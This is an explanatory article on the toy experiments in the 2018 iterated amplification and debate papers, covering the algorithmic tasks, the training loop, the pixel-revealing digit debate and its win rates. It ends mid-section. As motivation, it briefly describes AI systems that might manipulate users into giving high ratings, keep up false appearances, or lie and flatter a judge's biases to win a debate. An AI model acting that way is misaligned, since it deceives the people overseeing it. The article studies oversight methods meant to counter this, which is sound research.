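# Toy experiments in the 2018 amplification and debate papers and what they could show

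## The problem the two papers addressed

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people can't do themselves and whose results they can't check. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds up answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. Both methods belong to what researchers now call scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

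Both papers included small experiments. The amplification paper used five algorithmic puzzles, and the debate paper used a game of revealing pixels from handwritten digits and an informal guessing game between people. These tasks were far simpler than the ones the methods were meant for, partly because of what AI systems could do in 2018 and partly because of the nature of the problem.

### Where a training signal comes from

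A machine-learning system can improve at a task only if its developers have a training signal, which is some measure of how well the system does, such as labels, rewards or judgements, from which it can learn. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the amplification work, pointed out that the formal theory usually takes this signal as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

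For some tasks, a program can supply the training signal. It can count the score in a game of Go, or check that a list of numbers is in order, as many times as needed. Other tasks need a person. Nobody has a formula for driving well, but a passenger can tell a good drive from a bad one, and a model can learn from such judgements. For some tasks, neither a program nor a person can supply the signal. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of designing a transit system. One person cannot take in everything that bears on whether a design is good. A city could build the system and see how well it works, but each data point would take about ten years. They put economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network in the same group, and called such tasks "beyond human scale".

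Developers who lack a good training signal tend to settle for a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. The safety concern is that a measure that tracks the goal well enough under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises hard for the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues imagined a system trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report. It might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and training would reward either.

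More recent work on language models often divides tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if answers can be checked against a definite ground truth (a set of correct answers known independently), as with a mathematics problem, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creative writing. Designing a transit system fits neither category well. Much of what makes one design better than another is factual, such as how many people would ride it and what it would cost to maintain, but no one can find out these facts in time to train on them.

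### Iterated amplification

A person who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones, and iterated amplification uses this. In the paper's notation, H is the human expert and X is the model in training. H breaks a question into subquestions, has copies of X answer them, and combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. X then learns to produce that answer directly. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions simple enough to handle alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn, and the process repeats with harder questions. No one has to supply correct answers to the hard questions from outside.

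Christiano and colleagues gave the example of comparing two transit designs. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs such as disruption from building work. Estimating the construction cost splits further into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. Each smaller question is closer to something a person could judge than the full comparison is. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as arithmetic, such as which risks a city should accept, and they hoped X would learn these judgements along with the facts.

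The method assumes that people can identify the smaller pieces that make up any piece of the task, and that they can do the smallest pieces themselves. In the network-security case, OpenAI's example of a smallest piece was deciding whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, X still has something better than itself to learn from.

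### Debate

Debate is a game between two agents in front of a judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. The agents train by self-play, playing against copies of themselves and learning from the results, as the strongest Go programs of the time did. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer.

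The debate paper uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because an agent that abandons its answer concedes. The judge had not thought of the passport and did not know about the expedited service, but only has to weigh one point at a time.

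Much more could be said about Alaska and Bali, such as the beaches, the season and the flight. Each point has possible replies, and the full set of arguments branches into a tree far too large for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues argued that the judge does not need to read it, because if both agents are strong, each picks the line that serves it best, and the one path they follow is evidence about all the others. An amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play a single game, without being able to assess the moves. They also offered an analogy from complexity theory. With perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same judge checked a single agent's answer directly, it could settle only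 problems in NP, a class most theorists believe to be smaller.

All of this depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, agents trained only to win will end up telling the truth, because honesty is the winning strategy. Otherwise, the same training rewards the better liar. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the question of whether it holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check. The holiday example suits debate in this respect because anyone can look up how long a passport takes. It is less clear what would refute a misleading claim about which trip the judge would enjoy more.

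The two methods are closely related. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, although the debate paper appeared first. The methods differ mainly in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, separate copies of X answer them, and no copy has a position to defend. In debate, the agents answer each other's challenges while defending their initial answers, and the method relies on each agent to expose the other's mistakes.

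### A question about machines and a question about people

Each proposal depends on machine learning that might not work and on a human ability that might not exist. It helps to consider these separately, because an experiment can give a positive result for one without testing the other.

For amplification, the machine question is whether training converges when X learns from answers that it helped to produce. Those answers change as X changes, and there is no outside score to correct the training if it drifts. The human question is whether people can split up the problems that matter. Ought, a non-profit that was studying this with human participants, asked in a 2018 talk, "How decomposable is cognitive work?" and treated automating the work as a separate problem. Multiplying two large numbers is easy to break up, but a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook is much harder.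 A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has concepts and habits of thought that a group of strangers with fifteen minutes each will not have. Ought's speaker was not sure how to get around this.

In debate, the question about machines is whether self-play finds strong play and stays there. Irving and colleagues described one way it might not stay. Both agents learn to be honest and, with no lies to catch, forget how to catch them. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The question about people is whether they are good enough judges. If an agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other agent's reply may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) reports an example from an informal debate between people about theoretical computer science. A layperson who sat through the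 whole exchange chose the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

That paper also suggests that better agents could make a human judge's weaknesses worse, because debate amplifies the judge. A judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out may reach better conclusions than they could alone. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, the agents have a reason to confirm it, and they will do so more thoroughly the better they are at winning. If this is right, debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. The paper presents the threshold as an intuition and acknowledges that nobody knew which side of it people fall on.

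### Why the experiments used toy tasks

In 2018 nobody could run the natural test of debate, in which AI systems argue in ordinary language and people judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, said that the language modelling of the day was "insufficient for this task". Amplification faced a similar obstacle, because OpenAI considered tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype. OpenAI had also not yet put a person in the role of H, because that would introduce other complications.

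That obstacle has since largely gone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels for a stronger model's answers. Researchers can also study human judges directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it. The improvement is encouraging for debate with human judges, although they were still wrong about two times in five. When weaker language models judged, the results ranged from significant gains to losses.

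The other reason for using toy tasks is measurement, and better language models don't remove it. An experimenter has to know the right answers to find out whether a method produces them, but amplification and debate are meant for tasks where nobody knows the answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that if somebody did know them, it would be simpler to train on them directly. Experimenters can get around this by choosing a task with known answers and withholding them from the method being tested. For amplification, OpenAI chose puzzles such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Ordinary algorithms can solve these, but the experimenters, in their own words, "pretend we don't know" the solutions. For debate, Irving and colleagues chose images of handwritten digits with known labels and let the judge see only a few pixels, so that agents who know more than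 the judge could stand in for agents who think better.

The toy versions also replaced the people. A hand-written algorithm split up the questions in the amplification experiments, and a small image classifier judged the digit game. Both experiments therefore bear almost entirely on the machine question, and Christiano and colleagues said that theirs shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Only the guessing game about cats and dogs used human judges, and "AI safety via debate" reports only informal play of that game, with no formal experiment.

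At the time, OpenAI called the debate experiments "quite preliminary". It wrote that amplification was "in its very early stages" and that the company had completed experiments only on "simple toy algorithmic domains". It published the amplification work at that stage because it thought the method could prove to be a scalable approach to AI safety.

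## How iterated amplification was trained on five algorithmic tasks

In each amplification experiment, OpenAI trained a neural network on answers that the network had helped to produce. For comparison, it trained a second network on correct answers, as is usual. The tasks were puzzles about permutations, graphs and similar objects, so a program could check both networks' answers. The experiments measured how much worse the first network performed because it never saw the correct answers.

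### The training loop

In these experiments, H was a hand-written program and X was a neural network. Christiano and colleagues call H and several copies of X working on a question together Amplify^H(X), or the amplified system.

The researchers also trained a second network, H′, to imitate the expert, H. In the intended use H is a person, who could not split by hand the millions of questions X may need for training. But H only has to choose subquestions and combine subanswers, and the researchers expected a network to learn this from far fewer demonstrations than the whole task would need. H′ and X can then produce training examples without the expert.

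Four processes run side by side for the whole of training:

1. H answers some questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and they repeat this a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer. The system records every step.
2. H′ trains on these records. It learns to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ and X answer a much larger number of questions in the same way, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
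4. X trains on the stored pairs by supervised learning. It sees the question and learns to produce the final answer directly, without the subquestions.

H′ has to keep training as X improves, because it must predict how H reacts to X's subanswers, and those subanswers change. If H′ were trained only on H's reactions to X's early, nonsensical subanswers, it would handle sensible ones poorly.

X starts out answering at random, so the first correct answers have to come from H alone. H can ask what the paper calls primitive questions, which are simple look-ups that always return the correct answer immediately. From the start of training, H correctly answers any question that requires only these look-ups. X learns to copy those answers, and H and X can then answer progressively harder questions.

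OpenAI described the training as a series of stages, from small tasks to larger ones. In the experiments, the system sampled easy and hard subquestions together, with no schedule for moving from one to the other. Early in training it produced many wrong answers to the harder subquestions, and X trained on them. These did limited damage because X used each stored question-answer pair only about ten times before the system discarded it. As X improved, better answers replaced the wrong ones.

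The loop is similar to expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone and the network learns to imitate the search. The search optimises for winning, which the rules of Go define, but in amplification a right answer is defined only implicitly, by how H splits questions and combines the results. Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as showing that this kind of training can still work without an external definition of a right answer.

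### The five tasks

Every task has a context, such as a particular graph, and a set of questions about it. X reads the whole context, but H and H′ learn about it only by asking primitive questions or asking X. This copies a feature of the tasks the method is meant for. For example, a person might be able to split up a question about a hundred-page design document without having read all of it.

The size of each context depends on a number N, which rises from 8 to 64 during training.

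| Task | Context | Main question | Primitive questions | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N elements | Where does x end up after k applications of σ, for k from 2 to 63? | What is σ(x)? | Halve k and apply that power twice. If k is odd, apply σ once more. |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate y and z, then look up f(y, z). |
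| Union find | N vertices forming √N separate trees, with one labelled vertex in each tree | What is the label in the tree that contains x? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label, and if so which? | Find a vertex y on the path from x to the labelled vertex, then ask for the label in y's tree. |
| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits, with N non-zero values | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | What is f(x)? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums. |
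| Shortest path | A directed graph with N vertices and 2N edges | How many steps is it from x to y? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | Find the first vertex z on the path, ask for the distance from z to y, and add one. |

The decompositions for union find and shortest path are simplified here. The paper is slightly inconsistent about two of the tasks. Where it counts calls to H, it calls sequential assignments "expression evaluation". The main text describes union find as finding the root of a tree, while the appendix describes it as finding a label, as in the table. Both versions require X to work out which tree a vertex belongs to and report a fact about that tree.

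Sequential assignments is probably the easiest task to follow. Suppose the definitions include p := 3, q := 5, r := f(p, q) and s := f(r, p), and that f(3, 5) = 2 and f(2, 3) = 6. To find s, H looks up its definition, asks X for the values of r and p, and gets 2 and 3. H then looks up f(2, 3) and returns 6, without ever working out r. The full-size task has 64 definitions. The first eight are constants, and each later variable depends on two earlier ones.

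An ordinary program would go through the 64 definitions in order and evaluate each variable once. If H instead kept splitting questions until only look-ups remained, it would evaluate the same early variables over and over. In wildcard search, a pattern of six stars would split into 64 separate strings. Christiano and colleagues note that none of the five decompositions is efficient when a program carries it out in full. This was deliberate, because the experiments were meant to imitate a person who can combine the pieces but could never work through all of them. To do well, X has to find a faster way to reach the same answers.

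X learns only from questions and final answers, so it may solve the task by a completely different method from the one H used. Once trained, it does not split questions into subquestions.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) points out that each of the five tasks had its own model, trained from scratch, and that each question broke down into smaller questions of the same kind. For example, a power of a permutation splits into smaller powers of the same permutation. By contrast, comparing two transit designs would involve many kinds of subquestions, and a single model would have to answer them all.

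### A permutation question, step by step

A permutation is a rule that sends every element of a set to an element of the same set, and never sends two elements to the same place. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and let σ move them around a single loop:

1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 8 → 4 → 6 → 1

So σ(1) is 3, and σ²(1), which means applying σ twice, is 5. Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, H uses the rule

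σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 4, then asks X for σ⁶(4) and gets 7. Finally, H asks the primitive question σ(7), gets 8, and returns it as the answer.

H splits the question only once and does not check how X arrived at σ⁶(1). X learned sixth powers from other examples, in which H split each one into two third powers. It learned third powers from examples in which H applied σ three times, using only primitive questions. The full chain from 13 to 6 to 3 to single steps is therefore spread across training, and the system never carries it out for one question. Carrying it out would take 13 look-ups for σ¹³ and 63 for σ⁶³. With X's help, H needs two subanswers and at most one look-up, however large the power.

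This only works if X gets practice on the powers in between. If training never included sixth powers, X would have no good answer when H asked for one. Christiano and colleagues therefore drew the questions from five groups of powers, sorted by how many splits they need: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. The system picked a group at random and then a power within it, so each group supplied about a fifth of the questions. If it had picked evenly from all the powers between 2 and 63, over half would have come from the hardest group and only about 3% from the easiest, on which all the others depend. Choosing the mix was simple for permutations, but for a realistic task the designer would have to anticipate which subquestions might come up.

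#### What happens when a subanswer is wrong

Suppose X makes a mistake in the example above and answers 6 instead of 4 when H asks for σ⁶(1). H has no reason to doubt it, because 6 is a possible answer. H then asks for σ⁶(6), and X correctly answers 8. H looks up σ(8), gets 4, and returns 4. If H′ produces the same exchange, X will train on the claim that σ¹³(1) is 4.

In this task, one wrong subanswer always makes the final answer wrong if the other steps are right, because two different elements can never end up in the same place. A second mistake could cancel the first, but only by luck. Wildcard search tolerates errors slightly better because H adds two sums, so one that is too high by one and another that is too low by one would cancel.

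Because H needs two correct subanswers, errors grow with each level. If X were right 95% of the time on the easiest group, and its mistakes were independent, the amplified system would be right about 90% of the time on the next group (0.95 × 0.95). If X learned those answers exactly and never improved on the easiest group, its accuracy on the three groups after that would be about 81%, 66% and 44%. If X stayed at 95% on low powers, the method would therefore be of little use on high ones.

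Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy for each group over the course of training. On squares and cubes the amplified system soon reached almost 100%, since it did not need X. X's accuracy followed but was always lower, because X was learning to imitate the amplified system. The amplified system's accuracy on each harder group was slightly below X's accuracy on the group before, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. The paper describes X as chasing a moving target. As X gets closer to the amplified system, it makes that system better on the next group.

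So errors passed from smaller powers to larger ones, but they were not permanent. Once X stopped making a mistake on sixth powers, new examples of thirteenth powers no longer contained it, and X could unlearn what it had picked up from the old ones. The curves also drop suddenly wherever training moved to larger permutations, because the researchers measured accuracy on the largest ones X had encountered so far.

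Training on a model's own answers does not always go this well. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports what it calls error avalanches. Mistakes in a model's answers to n-digit problems made it worse at problems with n + 1 digits, and the mistakes accumulated over several rounds until performance collapsed. When the researchers simulated errors at a given round, the model tolerated them up to a point, after which its performance collapsed. Amplification has some protection because H's rule ties each hard answer to easier ones and the system keeps recomputing the hard answers. But that protection depends on X becoming very accurate on the easy questions. The permutation curves show that X did so in a task where the easiest answers came from perfect look-ups.

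### Shortest path, where the subquestion repeats the question

Halving a power gives a smaller question. Finding a path through a graph is not as simple to reduce, and its decomposition works differently.

The shortest path task uses two kinds of question that depend on each other. The first is the distance from x to y. H returns 1 if an edge runs directly from x to y. Otherwise H asks X for the first vertex on the path, z, and checks that an edge runs from x to z. If it does, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds one. If it doesn't, X's answer was impossible, and H returns a question mark, its symbol for inconsistent or inconclusive results. H can therefore catch some of X's mistakes, which it could not do with permutations.

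The second kind of question asks for the first vertex on the path from x to y. H asks X the same question and compares its answer with a second candidate, since otherwise X would only learn to repeat itself. H randomly chooses whether to get the second candidate by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of x. It then checks whether both candidates are neighbours of x. If only one is, H returns that one, and if neither is, H returns a random neighbour. If both are, H asks X for their distances to y and returns the closer one.

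For example, suppose that edges run from x to a and to b, and that y is four steps from a but only two from b. Early in training, X might output a as the first vertex. If H draws b as the random neighbour and X gives both distances correctly, H returns b, and X trains on that answer. X is then more likely to output b first the next time. If it does and H draws a, the comparison favours b again. H can choose only between X's first guess and the random neighbour each time, but X's first guess improves over many examples.

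The comparison needs correct distances, and X has to learn short ones before long ones, much as it learns low powers before high ones. H checks directly for an edge, so X can learn to recognise distances of one step. Those distances help H choose between candidates when y is two steps away, and the answers then help with three steps.

The last step of the decomposition, as printed, does not fit this account. It has H ask how far each candidate "is from z" and return the closer one, but z is one of the two candidates, so the comparison would not involve the destination. The step seems to require the distance from each candidate to y, and the example above assumes this. The forum post *Usable implementation of IDA available* links to the code that Christiano released for the paper, where a reader could check this.

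Evans and colleagues compare this decomposition to dynamic programming, a standard method for finding shortest paths that builds solutions from the solutions to smaller problems. To find the distance from s to t, dynamic programming takes the distance from s to each vertex with an edge to t, adds the last step, and keeps the smallest total. H considers only two candidates at a time, and so depends on seeing many examples. This is not much of a handicap in these graphs, which have twice as many edges as vertices. Each vertex has two outgoing edges on average, so a random neighbour has a good chance of being the right choice. A random suggestion would help far less often if there were thousands of possible next steps.

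### The network and the training schedule

X was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. One part read the context as a set of separate facts, such as the edges of a graph, and another part answered questions about it. Reading the context took most of the computation, so the researchers reused the result to answer many questions about each context. They estimated that this made training about ten times faster. H′ was a similar but separate network that received only the sequence of questions and answers.

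Training began with contexts of size 8. Whenever X reached at least 85% accuracy, the system raised the size, up to a maximum of 64. Half the examples were at the current size and the rest were smaller, so X kept training on easier cases.

The 85% refers to how well X predicted the answers in its own training data, which H′ and X had produced, rather than the correct answers. A schedule based on the correct answers would have used information that the method is supposed to do without. But X could in principle have moved on to larger problems by accurately predicting wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues prevented one version of this by leaving question marks out of the calculation, because X could easily learn to predict those without having learned the task.

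The network trained on correct answers also needed the gradual increase in size to learn the tasks in a reasonable time, so the increase was not specific to amplification. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) makes this less surprising. It studies a related problem in which a model has to learn the result of applying k permutations in a row. For a broad class of learning methods given only the final answers, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. For a Transformer that starts with short sequences and doubles their length at each stage, it grows only polynomially. The match with the 2018 experiments is loose, because the model in the later paper has to discover hidden permutations, while X could read σ in its context, and the 2018 schedule increased the size of the permutation, not the power. The doubling is closer to H's own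 rule, which builds σ⁶ from σ³ and σ¹³ from σ⁶.

X's training answers depend on X itself, so a sudden change in the network could spoil the next batch of answers, which would change the network again. To reduce this risk, the system answered subquestions with an averaged version of X rather than the latest one. The averaged version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were an average over roughly the last 1,000 batches. The researchers said that early experiments suggested this made training more stable, and that it did not slow learning much. Programs that learn to play games by estimating the value of each move use a similar technique for the same reason.

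### How it compared with training on correct answers

X learned all five tasks and came close to the accuracy of the network trained on correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps, which Christiano and colleagues described as "at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI said it had aimed only to match ordinary supervised learning while using less information.

The researchers tested both networks on problems held out of training. A third of these were of size 64, a third were of size 8, and the rest were spread evenly between. An average over this mixture could hide poor results on the largest problems, since a third of the test problems were of the easiest size. But the researchers reported that the curves looked essentially the same, and reached similar maximum accuracies, when they used only the hardest problems met so far.

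The comparison network, trained by ordinary supervised learning, would also have helped to explain a failure of amplification. Evans and colleagues point out that a small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single pass, even from correct answers. Amplification would fail with such a network because of the network's limits, not because of how it got its training answers. More generally, no method can always compress an exponentially large tree of subquestions into one quick answer. Supervised learning succeeded on these five tasks, so the Transformer was able to learn them. The main remaining difference between the two networks was the quality of their training answers, and the small gap between them suggests that the answers from H′ and X were nearly as useful as correct ones.

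Amplification roughly doubled the computation needed for each question, because the system had to produce an answer before X could learn from it. Producing each answer required running both X and H′ three to ten times. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. The researchers ran both processes in parallel, so training took no more wall-clock time.

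### What the number of calls to H measures

The largest difference between the two methods was in how much they needed from an expert. The network that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Under amplification, the number of calls to H over the whole of training was:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
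| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

On these figures, amplification needed the expert at least several hundred times less often, and thousands of times less often for some tasks. If a person had to supply each example, this reduction would make an otherwise impossible project possible, though still large.

X learned from far more than a few thousand examples. Each training run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, and each batch had 50 contexts with up to 64 or 128 questions apiece, depending on the task. If every batch had been full size and X had used each answer ten times, X would have learned from about 30 million to 130 million different answers. The true number was lower because early batches had fewer questions, but it was probably still in the tens of millions. X therefore needed roughly as much data as the other network did, and the saving came from having H′ and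 X produce that data.

The calls to H provided training data for H′, which had much less to learn than X. For permutations, H′ had to learn to halve a number, query that power twice, and add one more step if the number was odd. Because this rule is the same for every permutation, a few thousand demonstrations were enough. X had to learn the much harder task of computing values such as σ¹³(1) for permutations it had never seen. Union find and shortest path, which have longer rules with more branches, needed the most calls.

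A call to H also provides more information than a correct answer alone, because the record of H's work includes the subquestions and shows how the final answer depends on the subanswers. H could also ask primitive questions, which always got correct answers and weren't counted as calls to H. The comparison therefore shows how many times each method had to consult an expert, but is a weaker guide to how much work each consultation would take. If H were a person, splitting one question carefully might take far longer than labelling one image.

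Christiano and colleagues expected the number of calls to be much larger for realistic tasks, where H′ might have to be a high-quality language model just to imitate how a person splits questions. They still thought the general pattern would hold, because splitting a question with help from X should be easier than answering it without help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats which tasks can usefully be split as an open question.

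## How the digit debate was played and scored

The debate experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of labeled images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with pale strokes on a black background. By 2018, the best neural networks misread fewer than one in a hundred of these digits. Irving and colleagues made the task harder by letting the judge see only four or six of the 784 pixels.

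The game is a small version of a method that "AI safety via debate" proposes for questions with more material than a person can take in, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation. The agents would reveal small parts of the material as they argue. This works only if they cannot fake what they reveal. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the digit game, the players can reveal pixels but cannot alter them or argue in words, so a dishonest player can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

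### One six-pixel game

In the example from Irving and colleagues' blog post, the image shows a 5. Bob is honest and claims it is a 5, while Alice claims it is a 6. Both players see the whole image, and both name their digit before either reveals a pixel. They cannot change their claims later, a rule known as precommitment. They then take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. Every revealed pixel must be nonzero, meaning it is part of the pen stroke rather than the black background.

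A 5 and a 6 both curve round at the bottom. Alice reveals pixels along that curve, which fit a 6 as well as a 5. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where this 5 has ink and most 6s have none. After each player has revealed three pixels, the judge scores 5 above 6, and Bob wins.

The judge is an image classifier that gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, and more likely digits get higher scores. Under precommitment, the player whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores don't matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier sees the six pixels and gives 8 a score of 2.6, 5 a score of 2.1 and 6 a score of 1.4. Bob wins because his digit, 5, has a higher score than 6, although the classifier on its own would have answered 8.

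The classifier's input does not include the players' claims or any record of who revealed which pixel or in what order, so the same six pixels always produce the same ten scores. The claims decide which two of those scores count.

In debate as proposed, the agents choose what to argue for and may agree. In the digit experiment, the researchers made one player honest and the other a liar. If the honest player can beat every possible lie about an image, honesty is the winning strategy for that image. The honest player's win rate is meant to show how often this is true.

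### The judge

The judge was a small convolutional network, a neural network that detects local patterns in images, such as edges and strokes. Irving and colleagues took its design from *cnn_mnist.py* (2016), a beginners' tutorial for the TensorFlow software library. The network has two layers of pattern-detecting filters, 32 in the first and 64 in the second, then a layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. The researchers changed only the input, replacing the full image with two grids. One marked which pixels the players had revealed, and the other gave the values of those pixels, with zeros everywhere else.

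"AI Safety via Debate" used one judge for the six-pixel game and another for the four-pixel game. Each judge learned to predict an image's true label from the right number of nonzero pixels, picked at random each time the image came up. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 images and the four-pixel judge on 50,000, or about 64 and 107 passes through the training set. On random pixels, the trained six-pixel judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. Blind guessing would get about 10%.

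From then on, the researchers kept both judges fixed. Training a judge further during the debates would have required telling it after each game which player was right, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows that. The judges had already been trained on true labels, but only to recognize a digit from a random selection of its pixels. They had no practice with pixels chosen to mislead them.

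*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) had used the same order of training for a different reason. In its experiments, a teacher network picked examples from which a student network had to infer a concept. When the two networks trained together, they could settle on a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe might stand for "dog". When the student first trained alone on random examples and then stayed fixed, the teacher had to pick examples the student could interpret. For instance, it learned to convey a rectangle by giving two opposite corners. Keeping the student fixed mattered, because training it alone first and then training both networks together did not help.

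A fixed judge prevents private codes in the digit game too. If the judge had kept learning alongside the players, a pixel in some corner could have come to mean "this is a 7", regardless of the digit's shape. But Milli and colleagues' teacher always tried to help the student succeed, while one of the two players choosing pixels for the judge tries to make it fail.

### How the players chose their pixels

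Both players chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many ways the game could continue. Neither player was a neural network or learned anything. Before each move, the search ran 10,000 sampled continuations, called rollouts. Each rollout started from the pixels already revealed, picked further pixels for both sides until the game was over, and passed the resulting set to the judge to determine the winner. As results came in, the search focused on the more promising continuations. The player then made the move that the search had tried most often.

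The search also has to try moves that it knows little about. Irving and colleagues used a rule from AlphaGo Zero, which gives each possible move a bonus:

U(s, a) = c × P × √(total rollouts from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the current position, a is a pixel the player could reveal, and N(s, a) is the number of rollouts from s that have already tried that pixel. The bonus shrinks as more rollouts try the pixel. In AlphaGo Zero, P comes from a trained network that suggests good moves. The digit players had no such network, so P was the same for every pixel (one divided by the number of nonzero pixels), and c was 1. The paper prints the rule as if the search maximised this bonus alone, which would spread the rollouts evenly regardless of who won. AlphaGo Zero adds the bonus to the move's average result so far, and the digit players' search presumably did the same.

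If an image has 150 nonzero pixels, the players can reveal six of them in about ten trillion different orders, which lead to about 14 billion different sets. The four-pixel game has only about 20 million possible sets for the same image. In the six-pixel game, a search of 10,000 rollouts before the opening move can sample only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Before the last move, only 145 pixels remain, so the search can easily try them all. The play was therefore strong but not perfect, and it was weakest at the start.

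The players could also test any set of pixels on the actual judge, using the image under debate. A trained debater would have to apply what it had learned from some images to new ones, and could fail to do so. Irving and colleagues describe their set-up as the limiting case of debaters with no such failures. The judge could still make errors of this kind, because it was judging images it had not trained on. The experiment therefore measured the game's results under strong play, but did not test whether agents could learn to play that well.

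### The results

The researchers ran the game with four and six pixels, with either the honest player or the liar moving first, and with and without precommitment. Without precommitment, the liar does not have to name a digit and wins if the judge's top guess out of all ten digits is wrong.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
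|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the averages in the last column of the results, which give equal weight to the two orders of play. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. For six pixels with precommitment, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second, which average to 88.9%. The average is a fairer summary than either order alone because in a real debate nobody would know which agent was honest, so nobody could reserve the better turn for it.

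The honest player's win rate was higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels in every version of the game. The margin was narrowest, at 51.0% to 48.2%, with four pixels, no precommitment and the honest player moving first.

The judge did better when a liar chose half of its pixels than when all of them were chosen at random. In their blog post, Irving and colleagues suggested that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Random pixels often fall on parts of a stroke that many digits share. An honest player can choose the few that identify the digit, such as the top right corner of the 5, and the liar cannot hide them once they are revealed.

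### Nine lies for every image

The 88.9% result is more impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. A judge guessing between two claims would be right half the time, but under precommitment the honest player had to do much more than win one such contest.

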